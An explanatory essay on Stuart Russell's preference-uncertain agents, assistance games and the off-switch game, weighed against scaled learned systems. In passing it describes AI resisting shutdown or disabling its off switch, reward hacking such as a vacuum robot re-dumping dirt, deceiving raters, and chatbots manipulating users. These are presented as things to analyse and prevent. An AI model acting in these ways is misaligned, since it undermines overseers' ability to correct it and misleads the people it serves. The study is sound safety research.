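# Can AI designed to be uncertain about human preferences compete with scaled learned systems?

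## What is a preference-uncertain agent, and what would make it competitive?

A preference-uncertain agent is an AI system that tries to satisfy a person's preferences while explicitly representing its uncertainty about what they are. The idea comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who explained it for general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). So far such agents exist mostly as mathematics and research prototypes. Companies built the most capable AI systems by training very large neural networks on data and reward, not by programming their abilities by hand. Russell proposed his design to make AI safer, but a safer system that does less, costs more or arrives years late may attract too few users to protect many people.

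### The standard model and Russell's three principles

AI researchers early on adopted a notion of intelligence from rational choice theory, in which a machine is intelligent if it acts in ways likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective and the machine works out the rest. Russell (2022) calls this the standard model in *If We Succeed*. A route planner receives a destination and a quantity to minimize, such as travel time or distance. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Control theory, statistics and economics follow the same pattern.

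Russell argues that people are bad at specifying objectives. A textbook he co-wrote gives the example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. This problem is hidden in Go, where the objective is exact, but it appears in places like hospitals. Greater capability makes it worse, because the machine gets better at achieving an objective that someone specified by mistake. He also argues that such a machine would have a reason to resist correction, since it can achieve almost no objective once someone has switched it off.

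His alternative rests on three principles for designers, which Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates from the book. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

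Here, "what people do" includes their choices, commands, requests and permissions, as well as what they leave undone. The machine therefore treats a command as evidence about what the person wants, not as a new objective to pursue to the letter. It also doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should make coffee for the owner without wanting any itself.

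Uncertainty about preferences makes no difference if the machine can't learn more about them. Suppose it can't tell whether its owner would value some outcome at 10 or at −20. It may as well optimise the average of the two, as in the standard model. Averaging is no longer valid once the machine can learn more, so Russell sees the main difference between the two models as the flow of preference information from person to machine while the machine is running. He hopes the new model will lead to AI that is "provably beneficial", meaning that a theorem guarantees, under stated assumptions, that people will be content with its behaviour.

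### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had given the idea a mathematical form three years before the book. Russell was one of them. They defined a game between a human and a robot, where "robot" can mean any machine or program. The title's name for it, often shortened to CIRL, has since given way to "assistance game". The game consists of:

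- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and another for the robot, Aᴿ;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, encodes what this particular human wants;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), whose value both players receive;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the initial probabilities of each starting state and each θ;
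- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At every step, each player sees the state, acts, observes the other's action and receives the same reward. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without either being added as a separate goal.

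In a toy example from the same paper, a human wants office supplies and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The human moves first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the human's θ is 0.48, a very slight preference for staples. If the human ignored the robot, they would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, for a combined reward of about 47.8. Now suppose both understand that making one of each signals near-indifference. The human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the combined reward is 51. The human's first move earns 0.04 less than making two staples, but the total is more than three points higher because the robot learns that the human has almost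 no preference.

The message only works if the robot interprets it correctly. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done with other preferences. So the robot needs a user model, a set of assumptions about how a person with given preferences will act or speak.

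Solving for both players at once takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies is also the solution to a problem with a single decision-maker, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden, so the decision-maker works from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part. The decision-maker is like a coordinator who gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". The hidden state has only |S| × |Θ| possible values. The difficulty comes from the number of rules, which *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives as |Aᴴ| raised to the power |Θ|. With the three moves of the stationery game and just 20 possible values of θ, there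 are about 3.5 billion rules.

Fixing the user model in advance removes that explosion. If the designers assume a particular human policy π(aᴴ | s, θ), only the robot's policy remains to be chosen. The human's preferences, θ, become a hidden part of the state, and each human action is evidence about them. After seeing an action, the robot multiplies its old belief in each θ by the probability that a person with that θ would have taken that action, then rescales the results to sum to one. The problem is now an ordinary POMDP over the robot's own actions. It may still be very hard, but general methods exist for solving it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) starts from this version of the problem to train a building assistant for the video game Minecraft.

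The drawback is that the robot's inferences depend on the policy it assumes the person follows. If that user model is wrong, or the prior leaves out what the person really wants, the robot will update confidently towards the wrong preferences. Either error is usually called misspecification.

### The off-switch game

Whether a preference-uncertain agent lets people correct it can be calculated from the payoffs of its options. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

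Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot knows only the probabilities.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting for a perfectly rational human, who permits the good action and blocks the bad one, yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the robot waits, solely because its objective is to serve the human. But real people make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the human makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. The expected value of waiting is then 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20), or 6 − 14e, which is still better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7, about 43%. If the human decides by flipping a coin, waiting is worth −1, midway between acting and switching off, just as if the switch were controlled at random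 without a person.

The result changes a good deal if the robot starts out more confident. In the cases below, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that the action is good varies.

| Probability the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait | Waiting is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
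| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

Deference, meaning letting a human decide where the robot could have acted alone, thus depends on how unsure the robot is compared with how often the human errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. The expected gain from learning something before acting is called the value of information. If the robot is certain of the payoff, deferring is optimal only if the human never errs. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where deference would be wrong because the car can be quite sure what it is supposed to do and the toddler is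 a poor judge of driving.

They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best move is

Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here dπ/dU measures how much more likely the human is to permit the action as its value U rises, which is a rough measure of the human's judgement. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Δ increases with the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgement, and decreases with the strength of the robot's prior opinion and how often the human overrules it.

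Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it more deferential but less useful, which bears directly on whether such agents can compete. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who sells the robot to customers with varying tastes. They found that the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss from excess uncertainty is steeper the more options the robot has. The game also favors waiting for the human, because asking has no penalty, there is only one decision, and the human is the only source of information. (With other sources available, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn, and decide later.) If asking subtracted even half a point, the robot in the third row of the table should stop asking, because a perfect human adds only 0.2.

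### How a language-model assistant differs

Companies make assistants such as ChatGPT differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* outlines the process. In pretraining, a network processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other data over weeks or months; a language model learns to predict the next word. The resulting model can continue a document but is poor at conversation. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this stage into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too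 far from its starting point. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards the model when its solution to a maths problem is correct or its code works. InstructGPT, whose recipe OpenAI reused with small changes for ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Later recipes have many more stages and far more data.

RLHF partly follows Russell's third principle, since it learns from human behaviour. But the information about preferences comes mostly from paid raters during training, and the reward model reduces it to a single score. When someone later uses the assistant, no component has to keep a range of guesses about what that user wants and revise them during the conversation. RLHF also usually treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, so a question asked now can't earn credit for the better answer it makes possible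 two turns later. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that this discourages clarifying questions and hedged replies. They add that raters can be fooled, so the training may reward an answer that only looks helpful. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on how well the assistant satisfies the person's actual preferences, whether or not the person notices.

A language model can still ask questions and back down. People ask questions and accept corrections throughout its training text, and raters may like it when a model does the same. But any such habit comes from the training data and the ratings, and the design has no term like Δ from which one could calculate when it will appear.

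Language models don't fit the standard model neatly either. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) described them as imitators of people more than optimisers of a fixed objective, and thought this made things worse. He argued that because people have goals, a good imitation of them is likely to contain goals too, which the machine may pursue as its own. He mentioned chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them. His description fits pretraining best, since the reinforcement learning that follows does optimise a reward fixed in advance. Today's assistants therefore probably have some traits of both imitators and optimisers.

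### Ability, cost and date

Whether preference-uncertain agents can compete depends on the kind of competitiveness in question. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with its rivals), cost (what it takes to build and run) and date (how soon it can exist). A design can do well on one of these and very badly on another.

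The off-switch game gives some grounds for optimism about ability. When the hard part of a job is knowing what the customer wants, well-calibrated uncertainty raises the payoff, as it did from 0 to 6 in the first example. Most jobs also require knowledge of the world, such as how to write software or read a contract. The assistance game doesn't provide that knowledge, so it has to come from the system that solves the game.

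Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a preference-uncertain rival would presumably need comparable money before anybody knew whether it worked. Once running, the agent also has to keep track of many possible preferences and plan across them, and its questions take up some of the user's time.

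The proposal looks weakest at present on timing. In his 2024 talk, Russell said that his side was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game solver, and that this was "still some distance away". Researchers are still working out the basic theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 conference paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues including Russell, presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the players repeat many times, ten years after assistance games were defined in 2016. The natural measure of this sort of shortfall is the lag, the number of months by which a design trails the frontier, the most capable AI of the day.

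How much a lag matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first project past some threshold gains a decisive advantage. In that race, a system twice as capable at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually over decades, the date hardly matters and the best combination of performance and price wins. He also rates an approach close to Russell's aims, training state-of-the-art AI to have human values. He guesses that it would be slow to get right but strong on performance and fairly strong on cost, because it would add to the best existing systems rather than replace them. He calls these ratings "mere hot takes".

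### The argument for retrofitting

One can accept the whole analysis of the off switch and still doubt that anyone will build such agents. The argument goes:

1. The capability of today's best AI comes from scaling up learning: more data, more computation and larger networks.
2. Agents that people engineer to Russell's principles can't match systems made in this way.
3. Customers and companies will therefore pass them over.
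4. So the principles are better added to learned systems, by further training or by software around the model, than used to replace those systems. This is retrofitting.

Russell rejects the opening claim, or at least that it will continue to hold. In 2022 he called it overly optimistic to think that general-purpose AI needs only more data or computing power, and he expected the field to shift over the next decade from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems based on logic and probability. He acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed. Two years later he still thought that language models might be a detour. If he is right, the leading systems will eventually move towards his approach, but if scaling keeps working, his design will have to catch up with systems that keep improving.

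The claim that engineered agents can't match learned ones is plausible if "engineered" means built from rules and representations that people write by hand. But an assistance game defines a problem and leaves open how to solve it. A large network can solve it, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games instead of RLHF in the post-training of language models. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the two 2016 papers, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that he saw assistance games "first and foremost" as an analytical tool. He doubted that the methods then available for tracking uncertainty could handle the kind of system that would be dangerous. On that reading, the principles were never tied to one way of building AI, and adapting learned systems is closer to replacing them than the argument implies.

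Whether customers would reject a weaker product depends on how much weaker it is, whether they value being asked what they want, and whether the law allows the stronger product to be sold. These are empirical questions, and a product three months behind would fare very differently from one ten years behind.

If preference-uncertain agents can't compete, retrofitting is the only option left, but it may not work either. Russell thinks trying to make a finished AI safe is a trap, and compares it to being handed an alien spaceship and told to make its contents safe for humanity. He wants systems that are safe by construction. The comparison seems too strong for a language model, whose developers choose its data and rewards and can train it again. But retrofitting would still have to produce a trained network in which deference depends on uncertainty in roughly the way it does in the off-switch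 game, including in situations that nobody tested.

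## Where does the capability of today's strongest AI come from?

The argument for retrofitting begins with the claim that AI became capable because companies scaled up learning. That claim combines two separate ideas: that nobody wrote the abilities by hand, and that more data, more computation and larger networks were enough to produce them. Russell has long expected AI to need more than scale.

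### The breakthroughs Russell expected

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that algorithms, more than hardware, were holding AI back, and he listed conceptual breakthroughs the field still needed. Machines would have to understand language and have common sense. They would have to learn cumulatively, building new knowledge on old as human culture does. They would have to discover the larger units of action that make a long plan manageable. Someone flying to Paris, for example, thinks about booking a ticket and packing a bag, not about millions of muscle movements. Machines would also have to manage their own thinking by deciding what is worth considering next. Russell left open how long these breakthroughs would take and whether more obstacles would follow.

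Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, agreed with much of the book but not with this part. He could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone, without anyone solving those problems one by one. A network might learn hierarchy during training because hierarchy improves its score. Shah thought OpenAI and DeepMind were already working on roughly that assumption.

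To clarify the disagreement, Shah sketched the kind of AI that the book seemed to describe, stressing that the sketch was his own and not Russell's. The machine has explicit beliefs and plans. Programmers wrote its hierarchical planning algorithm, so they can inspect the inputs and outputs and see which options it is considering. Causal reasoning works the same way. Deep learning only supplies perception, much as eyesight supplies raw material for human thought, and people don't worry that their eyesight will take control of them. Clever algorithms handle the vast number of possible plans, so the machine needs little computation and is cheap to run.

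Russell's principles would be fairly easy to install in a machine with an explicit objective and a planner. Its programmers would replace the objective with a probability distribution over human preferences and let the planner work with that. The main remaining problems would be misspecification and the amount of computation needed to find a good plan, both of which already appear in the mathematics of assistance games. A network trained end to end has no obvious place to make this change, and Shah added that a learned program might pursue goals its designers never chose.

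So the dispute over breakthroughs affects both how far ahead the rivals will be and whether anyone can put the principles into the best available technology without starting again.

### Sutton's case for general methods

A few months before the book appeared, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay that became the standard statement of the opposing view. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

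His reasoning starts from the falling price of computation. Over the few years a research project lasts, the computation available hardly changes, so the easiest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This works, and the researchers find it satisfying. But over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far more plentiful, and methods full of human knowledge tend to be too complicated to take advantage of it. Their progress levels off, and eventually someone gets better results with a simpler method and more computation.

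Sutton gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with learning by self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built around knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on built-in human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks.

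Sutton's essay credits search as much as learning, though people often remember it as a case for bigger networks. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. The winning methods all kept improving as computation grew.

One can object that these examples favour extra computation because they have clear measures of success. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, and transcripts and image labels are easy to score. AI systems also still use some built-in knowledge. Sutton himself notes that vision networks keep convolution, which in effect assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. Russell's favourite counterexample is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. In Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, a news report from early 2026, he credits its success to the physics and chemistry that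 its makers built into the learning process.

By Sutton's standard, the vulnerable parts of Russell's programme are the user model and any hand-built planner, not the idea of being uncertain about what people want. Sutton lists "multiple agents" among the things that researchers should stop trying to capture in simple, built-in ways, and a hand-written model of how people behave is one such attempt. The assistance game itself only defines a problem, which search and learning can then be used to tackle.

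### Russell on language models

In his 2024 talk, Russell suggested that language models might be a detour. He said that scaling them up was not the answer and that many basic concepts were still missing. He mentioned that Peter Norvig, with whom he wrote the field's standard textbook, disagrees. Norvig thinks researchers already have the basic template for general-purpose AI, as the Wright brothers had for the aeroplane.

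Over the next year Russell's statements became more specific, and so easier to check. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he said that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Slashdot quotes him as saying in 2025 that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued about a year earlier. By December he was telling a journalist that "we may have reached pretty much the plateau", because companies had used up all the high-quality text. The same interview, Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports that he had been marking student papers the night before and dismissed as "word salad" a couple that he believed AI had written. Student essays are a poor guide to what the strongest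 models can do.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Russell helped organise the report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the respondents came from academia, so most of them probably had not seen unreleased models. The question was also about reaching AGI, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a decade of rapid improvement, which would be enough for scaled systems to outperform a rival design.

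Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, took a position in between. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divided recent AI history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling up to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. He expected making models another 100 times bigger to make a difference, but not to transform what they can do.

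Russell told Whitworth that the AI bubble had a 75% chance of bursting, and hoped that this might give the world a decade to redirect the technology. A month later he put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs arriving before that happened at about 25%, calling it a gut feeling. A crash would give his design time to catch up, since the leaders would slow down, but it would not make the design more capable.

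### Circuits and programs

These forecasts rest on a technical argument that Russell has repeated in several interviews. He says the field is training circuits when it should be finding a way to train programs.

A circuit in this sense is a fixed arrangement of simple operations that the input passes through once, whereas a program can loop. Suppose the task is to determine whether a row of digits contains an odd number of 1s. A program can do this for a row of any length with a few lines of code that go along the row and flip a switch at each 1. A circuit needs separate components for each position, so one built for 20 digits can't process a 21st. A trained network may also never learn the rule, store many special cases instead, and still be right nearly all the time.

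Russell told Live Science that circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, "essentially as a glorified lookup table". They need huge amounts of data and still have gaps. His evidence is that ordinary human players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. A group of connected stones in Go can have any size and shape, so it is much easier to handle with a loop than without one.

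In ERR's *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, Russell also explains why the field went this way. Training has to improve a system in many small steps. A network allows this, but almost any small change to a program stops it from working. Russell would like to see programming languages sturdy enough for code to improve through continuous change, and he complains that researchers have rushed after the one idea that more or less works. He compares the present enthusiasm for language models with the mid-1980s boom in expert systems (programs made of hand-written rules). Some researchers kept working on neural networks through that boom, and without them there would be no language models now.

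This is a good reason for universities to keep exploring other approaches. As an account of what current AI can't do, it applies best to a network that answers in a single pass. A model that reasons before answering writes down intermediate steps and reads them back in, so it runs the same circuit in a loop. It can also write and run an ordinary program. Russell partly acknowledges this in the same interview, where he says that a model with time to think can do more work, just as some chess moves take effort and others don't. His complaint about how much data these systems need holds up better, since a model can only loop usefully after a very large amount of training.

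### What has happened since

One measure of progress is an AI system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the time horizon of coding agents in February 2026 at about half an hour for some tasks that they completed reliably, up from under ten minutes a year before. Models have since gone well beyond that. The report also notes that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. They still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long pieces of work.

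In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof, together with a report on AI speeding up AI research, had spooked many in the industry.

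This is hard to reconcile with a plateau in late 2025. Russell seems to agree, at least about mathematics. Soon after the proof, he said in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that AI systems were already better mathematicians than all the maths professors. The same month, in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he admitted that he sees less of the newest models than the people running the companies do, and can't say how advanced the best of them are.

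The 2019 list of breakthroughs has held up unevenly. Language is the clearest evidence against it. In the Estonian interview, Russell recalls that when he was revising the textbook in 2019, nobody expected paragraphs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to be true, only grammatical. Through training, models have since learned to answer expert-level science questions. They have also made progress on managing mental activity, since a reasoning model has to choose which line of thought to pursue and when to drop it. The proof suggests progress on hierarchy too, because it is hard to see how anyone could organise one that long without breaking it into lemmas and smaller lemmas. However, Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so some of that structure may be his.

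Cumulative learning looks like the least solved problem. A model can use what people have written and its own notes within a project. But its network normally stays the same after release, so it doesn't retain what the model works out for one user.

Russell described the change since 2019 when he was asked how he would update the textbook. He said the 2020 edition already contained the foundations of large language models. A new edition would report that the models had grown and that companies train them on far more data. It would also add post-training and reasoning, which didn't exist in their current form when he and Norvig were writing. He didn't think this would be a very big revision. His account is close to what Shah had said might happen.

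### How much of the progress is scaling?

Russell's qualification "in the conventional sense" matters, however, because post-training and reasoning differ from simply scaling up the initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more computation in initial training continues to help. So by early 2026, conventional scaling still worked but was no longer the main source of improvement.

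Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks weakens the argument about text running out. The feedback comes from a checker, so a model can make as many practice attempts as its developers will pay for. Go programs similarly stopped depending on records of human games once they learned through self-play.

Computation at run time is the other large contributor. According to Bengio and colleagues, letting models generate intermediate steps before they answer has brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Some simple arithmetic shows why checkable subjects benefit so much. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a statement on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

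1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ,

which is about 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. If a computer can check proofs, the model only has to succeed once, because the checker throws out the failures. Without a checker, somebody has to pick out roughly five good answers from 500. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that lacks the key idea may fail every time. But the calculation makes clear how much a cheap and reliable test is worth, both for searching through answers and for training on them.

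This is Sutton's pairing of search and learning again, and both he and Russell can cite it in support of their views. In early 2026 Russell described reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that work systematically through possible steps of thought. He considered this closer to AGI than a language model alone, though probably still not enough. His description fits a system whose search was written by programmers better than it fits a model that learned through reinforcement learning to try an approach, notice a mistake and back up.

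Tools also contribute to the capability of today's strongest AI. In the 2024 talk, Russell recommended building "formal oracles", AI systems whose only job is to choose the next mathematically correct step in a proof. He thought they would be reasonably easy to prove safe and could still be enormously powerful. The Riemann proof partly supports his view, because a learned system proposed the steps and an old-fashioned logical program checked that they were valid. But the learned system was a general-purpose language model, with none of the confinement that made the oracle attractive as a safety measure.

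Better algorithms also produce more capability from a given amount of computation. Live Science cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched the performance of expensive American models at a fraction of the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer uses four times as much computation each year and that better methods cut the computation needed for any given result to a third. Together these equal a twelvefold increase in computation, of which, on a logarithmic scale, 56% comes from added computation and 44% from algorithms. This split assumes that the two are independent, and they may well not be. Some methods help only in very large models, and researchers need a lot of computation to discover which methods work, so a precise percentage for "scaling alone" would probably be less meaningful than it seemed.

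The first step of the argument for retrofitting therefore needs rewording, because learning and search, backed by a great deal of computation and some ingenuity in applying it, explain today's best AI much better than more data and larger networks alone. This change leaves room for a design that specifies the problem differently and then solves it with the same methods, but it doesn't help a design that depends on hand-written knowledge.

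### Evidence that would favour Russell

If developers used ten times as much computation for initial training, reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning, and capability barely improved, that would be the clearest sign that Russell is right about missing concepts. The evidence would be even stronger if a system with explicit beliefs and plans then did better with much less data.

Failures that persist as models grow would also support him, especially failures on easy cases of a rule the model seems to have mastered. The vulnerability of Go programs is one example, as are some of the weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues list. However, a weakness that shrinks with each new model is evidence for the other side.

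Open-ended research may be the most informative test of Russell's list. A mathematician trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis knows what would count as success, and a computer can check the proof. Much scientific work has no such target. Someone has to choose a question worth asking, notice when an experiment has measured the wrong thing, and build on partial results for months. These demands resemble two items on the list, cumulative learning and the management of mental activity. If models kept proving famous theorems but still did this kind of research poorly, the list would seem much more plausible than the past two years have made it seem. Weak results alone would not settle the matter, because feedback in such work is slow and scarce, which would hold back learning even if no concept were missing. It would be more informative to see whether the results improve as developers add computation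 and practice.

Even if Russell is right on this question, his design might not catch up with its rivals. The companies with the largest models could adopt any new concept as soon as someone published it, and if AI is speeding up AI research, a learned system might be the one to find it. Preference-uncertain agents would gain an advantage only if developers could use the missing ideas in an explicit, modular system but couldn't easily add them to a large network.

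## How far have agents built as assistance games been scaled?

If a large network can solve an assistance game, developers can build a preference-uncertain agent with the same learning and search that produced today's strongest AI. From 2016 to 2025 this was mostly a hope, because researchers had solved these games only when the agent had a handful of possible goals. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley trained an agent on a game with far more possible goals than anyone could list.

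### Why assistance games are hard to solve

An agent that doesn't know what its user wants has to plan from its belief about what they want, and that belief changes with everything the user does. Its plan therefore needs a separate branch for each thing the user might do next.

Suppose a person and a robot cook a meal from two ingredients, and on each turn each of them adds a unit of one ingredient or does nothing. The robot has three possible one-step plans, one for each action. A two-step plan consists of an action now and a reply to each of the person's three possible moves, which gives 3 × 3³ = 81 plans. There are about 1.6 million three-step plans and roughly 10¹⁹ four-step plans. Good solvers skip most of these, but no known method avoids this growth in general.

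That count applies when the person follows a fixed policy. If the person is also planning around the robot, a standard solver has to choose the person's rule too. With six possible recipes, it has 2,187 combinations of rule and robot action to choose from at each step.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* removed this extra burden. The new method relies on the person already knowing their own preferences. When the solver evaluates a robot plan, it has the robot's reply to each of the person's moves, so it can calculate the person's best move directly and ignore the other rules. With two ingredients and three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six in about 0.3 seconds. Six recipes is still very few, and the team considered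 itself far from handling real-world problems.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a simple repeated game in which the person acts on their current preference, the assistant responds, and both see the reward before the next round. Over many rounds, their algorithms come close to guaranteeing 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. Even in this game, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems that most theorists believe are different turn out to be the same. This limit applies to the worst case, and helping someone build a house may be much easier.

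Faster planning doesn't help an agent whose user model is wrong. In kitchen experiments with four recipes, the person and robot made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the person chose actions that helped the robot guess the recipe. For example, someone who wants soup might add tomatoes first, because the sandwich has none. Success dropped to about 70% when the person acted as if cooking alone, and to about 40% when they also made mistakes.

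*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* contains a small example in which a wrong user model leaves the robot impossible to correct. A person and a robot are stacking blocks into one of two shapes. For the shape that the person wants, the next block has to go at the side. For the other shape, it could equally well go at the side or on top. The person puts it at the side. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it would expect this move with certainty if they want the one shape, and half the time if they want the other. If it started with probability b on the right shape, it now has

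b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

When b is below one third, the result is still below one half. The robot then finishes the wrong shape, and the person has no move that can prevent this. A robot that expects the person to be signalling interprets the same move correctly. The paper's method finds exact solutions when a single move can settle what the person wants, but the paper tests it only on this block-stacking task. General games remain too hard to solve while the robot is running.

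### A house-building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Most earlier experiments had around ten possible rewards or fewer, small two-dimensional grids, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Minecraft Building Assistance Game to be harder. In it, a person builds a house and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. On each turn a player can do nothing, move, break a block or place one, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some out of training for testing.

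The hidden preference θ is the finished house. Let d(s, θ) be the number of blocks left to place or break to turn the current state s into that house. Both players receive the reduction in that number, d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ), where s′ is the state after their latest actions, so a correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1.

The agent handles more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses without listing them. It keeps a separate probability distribution over block types for each of the 1,100 cells. The reward is a sum over cells, so the agent can calculate the expected value of placing a block from that cell's distribution alone. If a cell has a 70% chance of being stone in the finished house and a 30% chance of being empty, placing stone there has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

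Many human goals don't divide into parts that can be guessed separately. Whether a clause belongs in a contract, for example, can depend on all the other clauses. Separate guesses also can't express "either a flat roof or a pitched one, but not a mixture", at least until the person has placed enough blocks to make one of them likely.

### Why a standard method failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that plays many episodes and makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. They trained the assistant alongside a network that imitates human players. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see, but learned almost nothing when the house was hidden.

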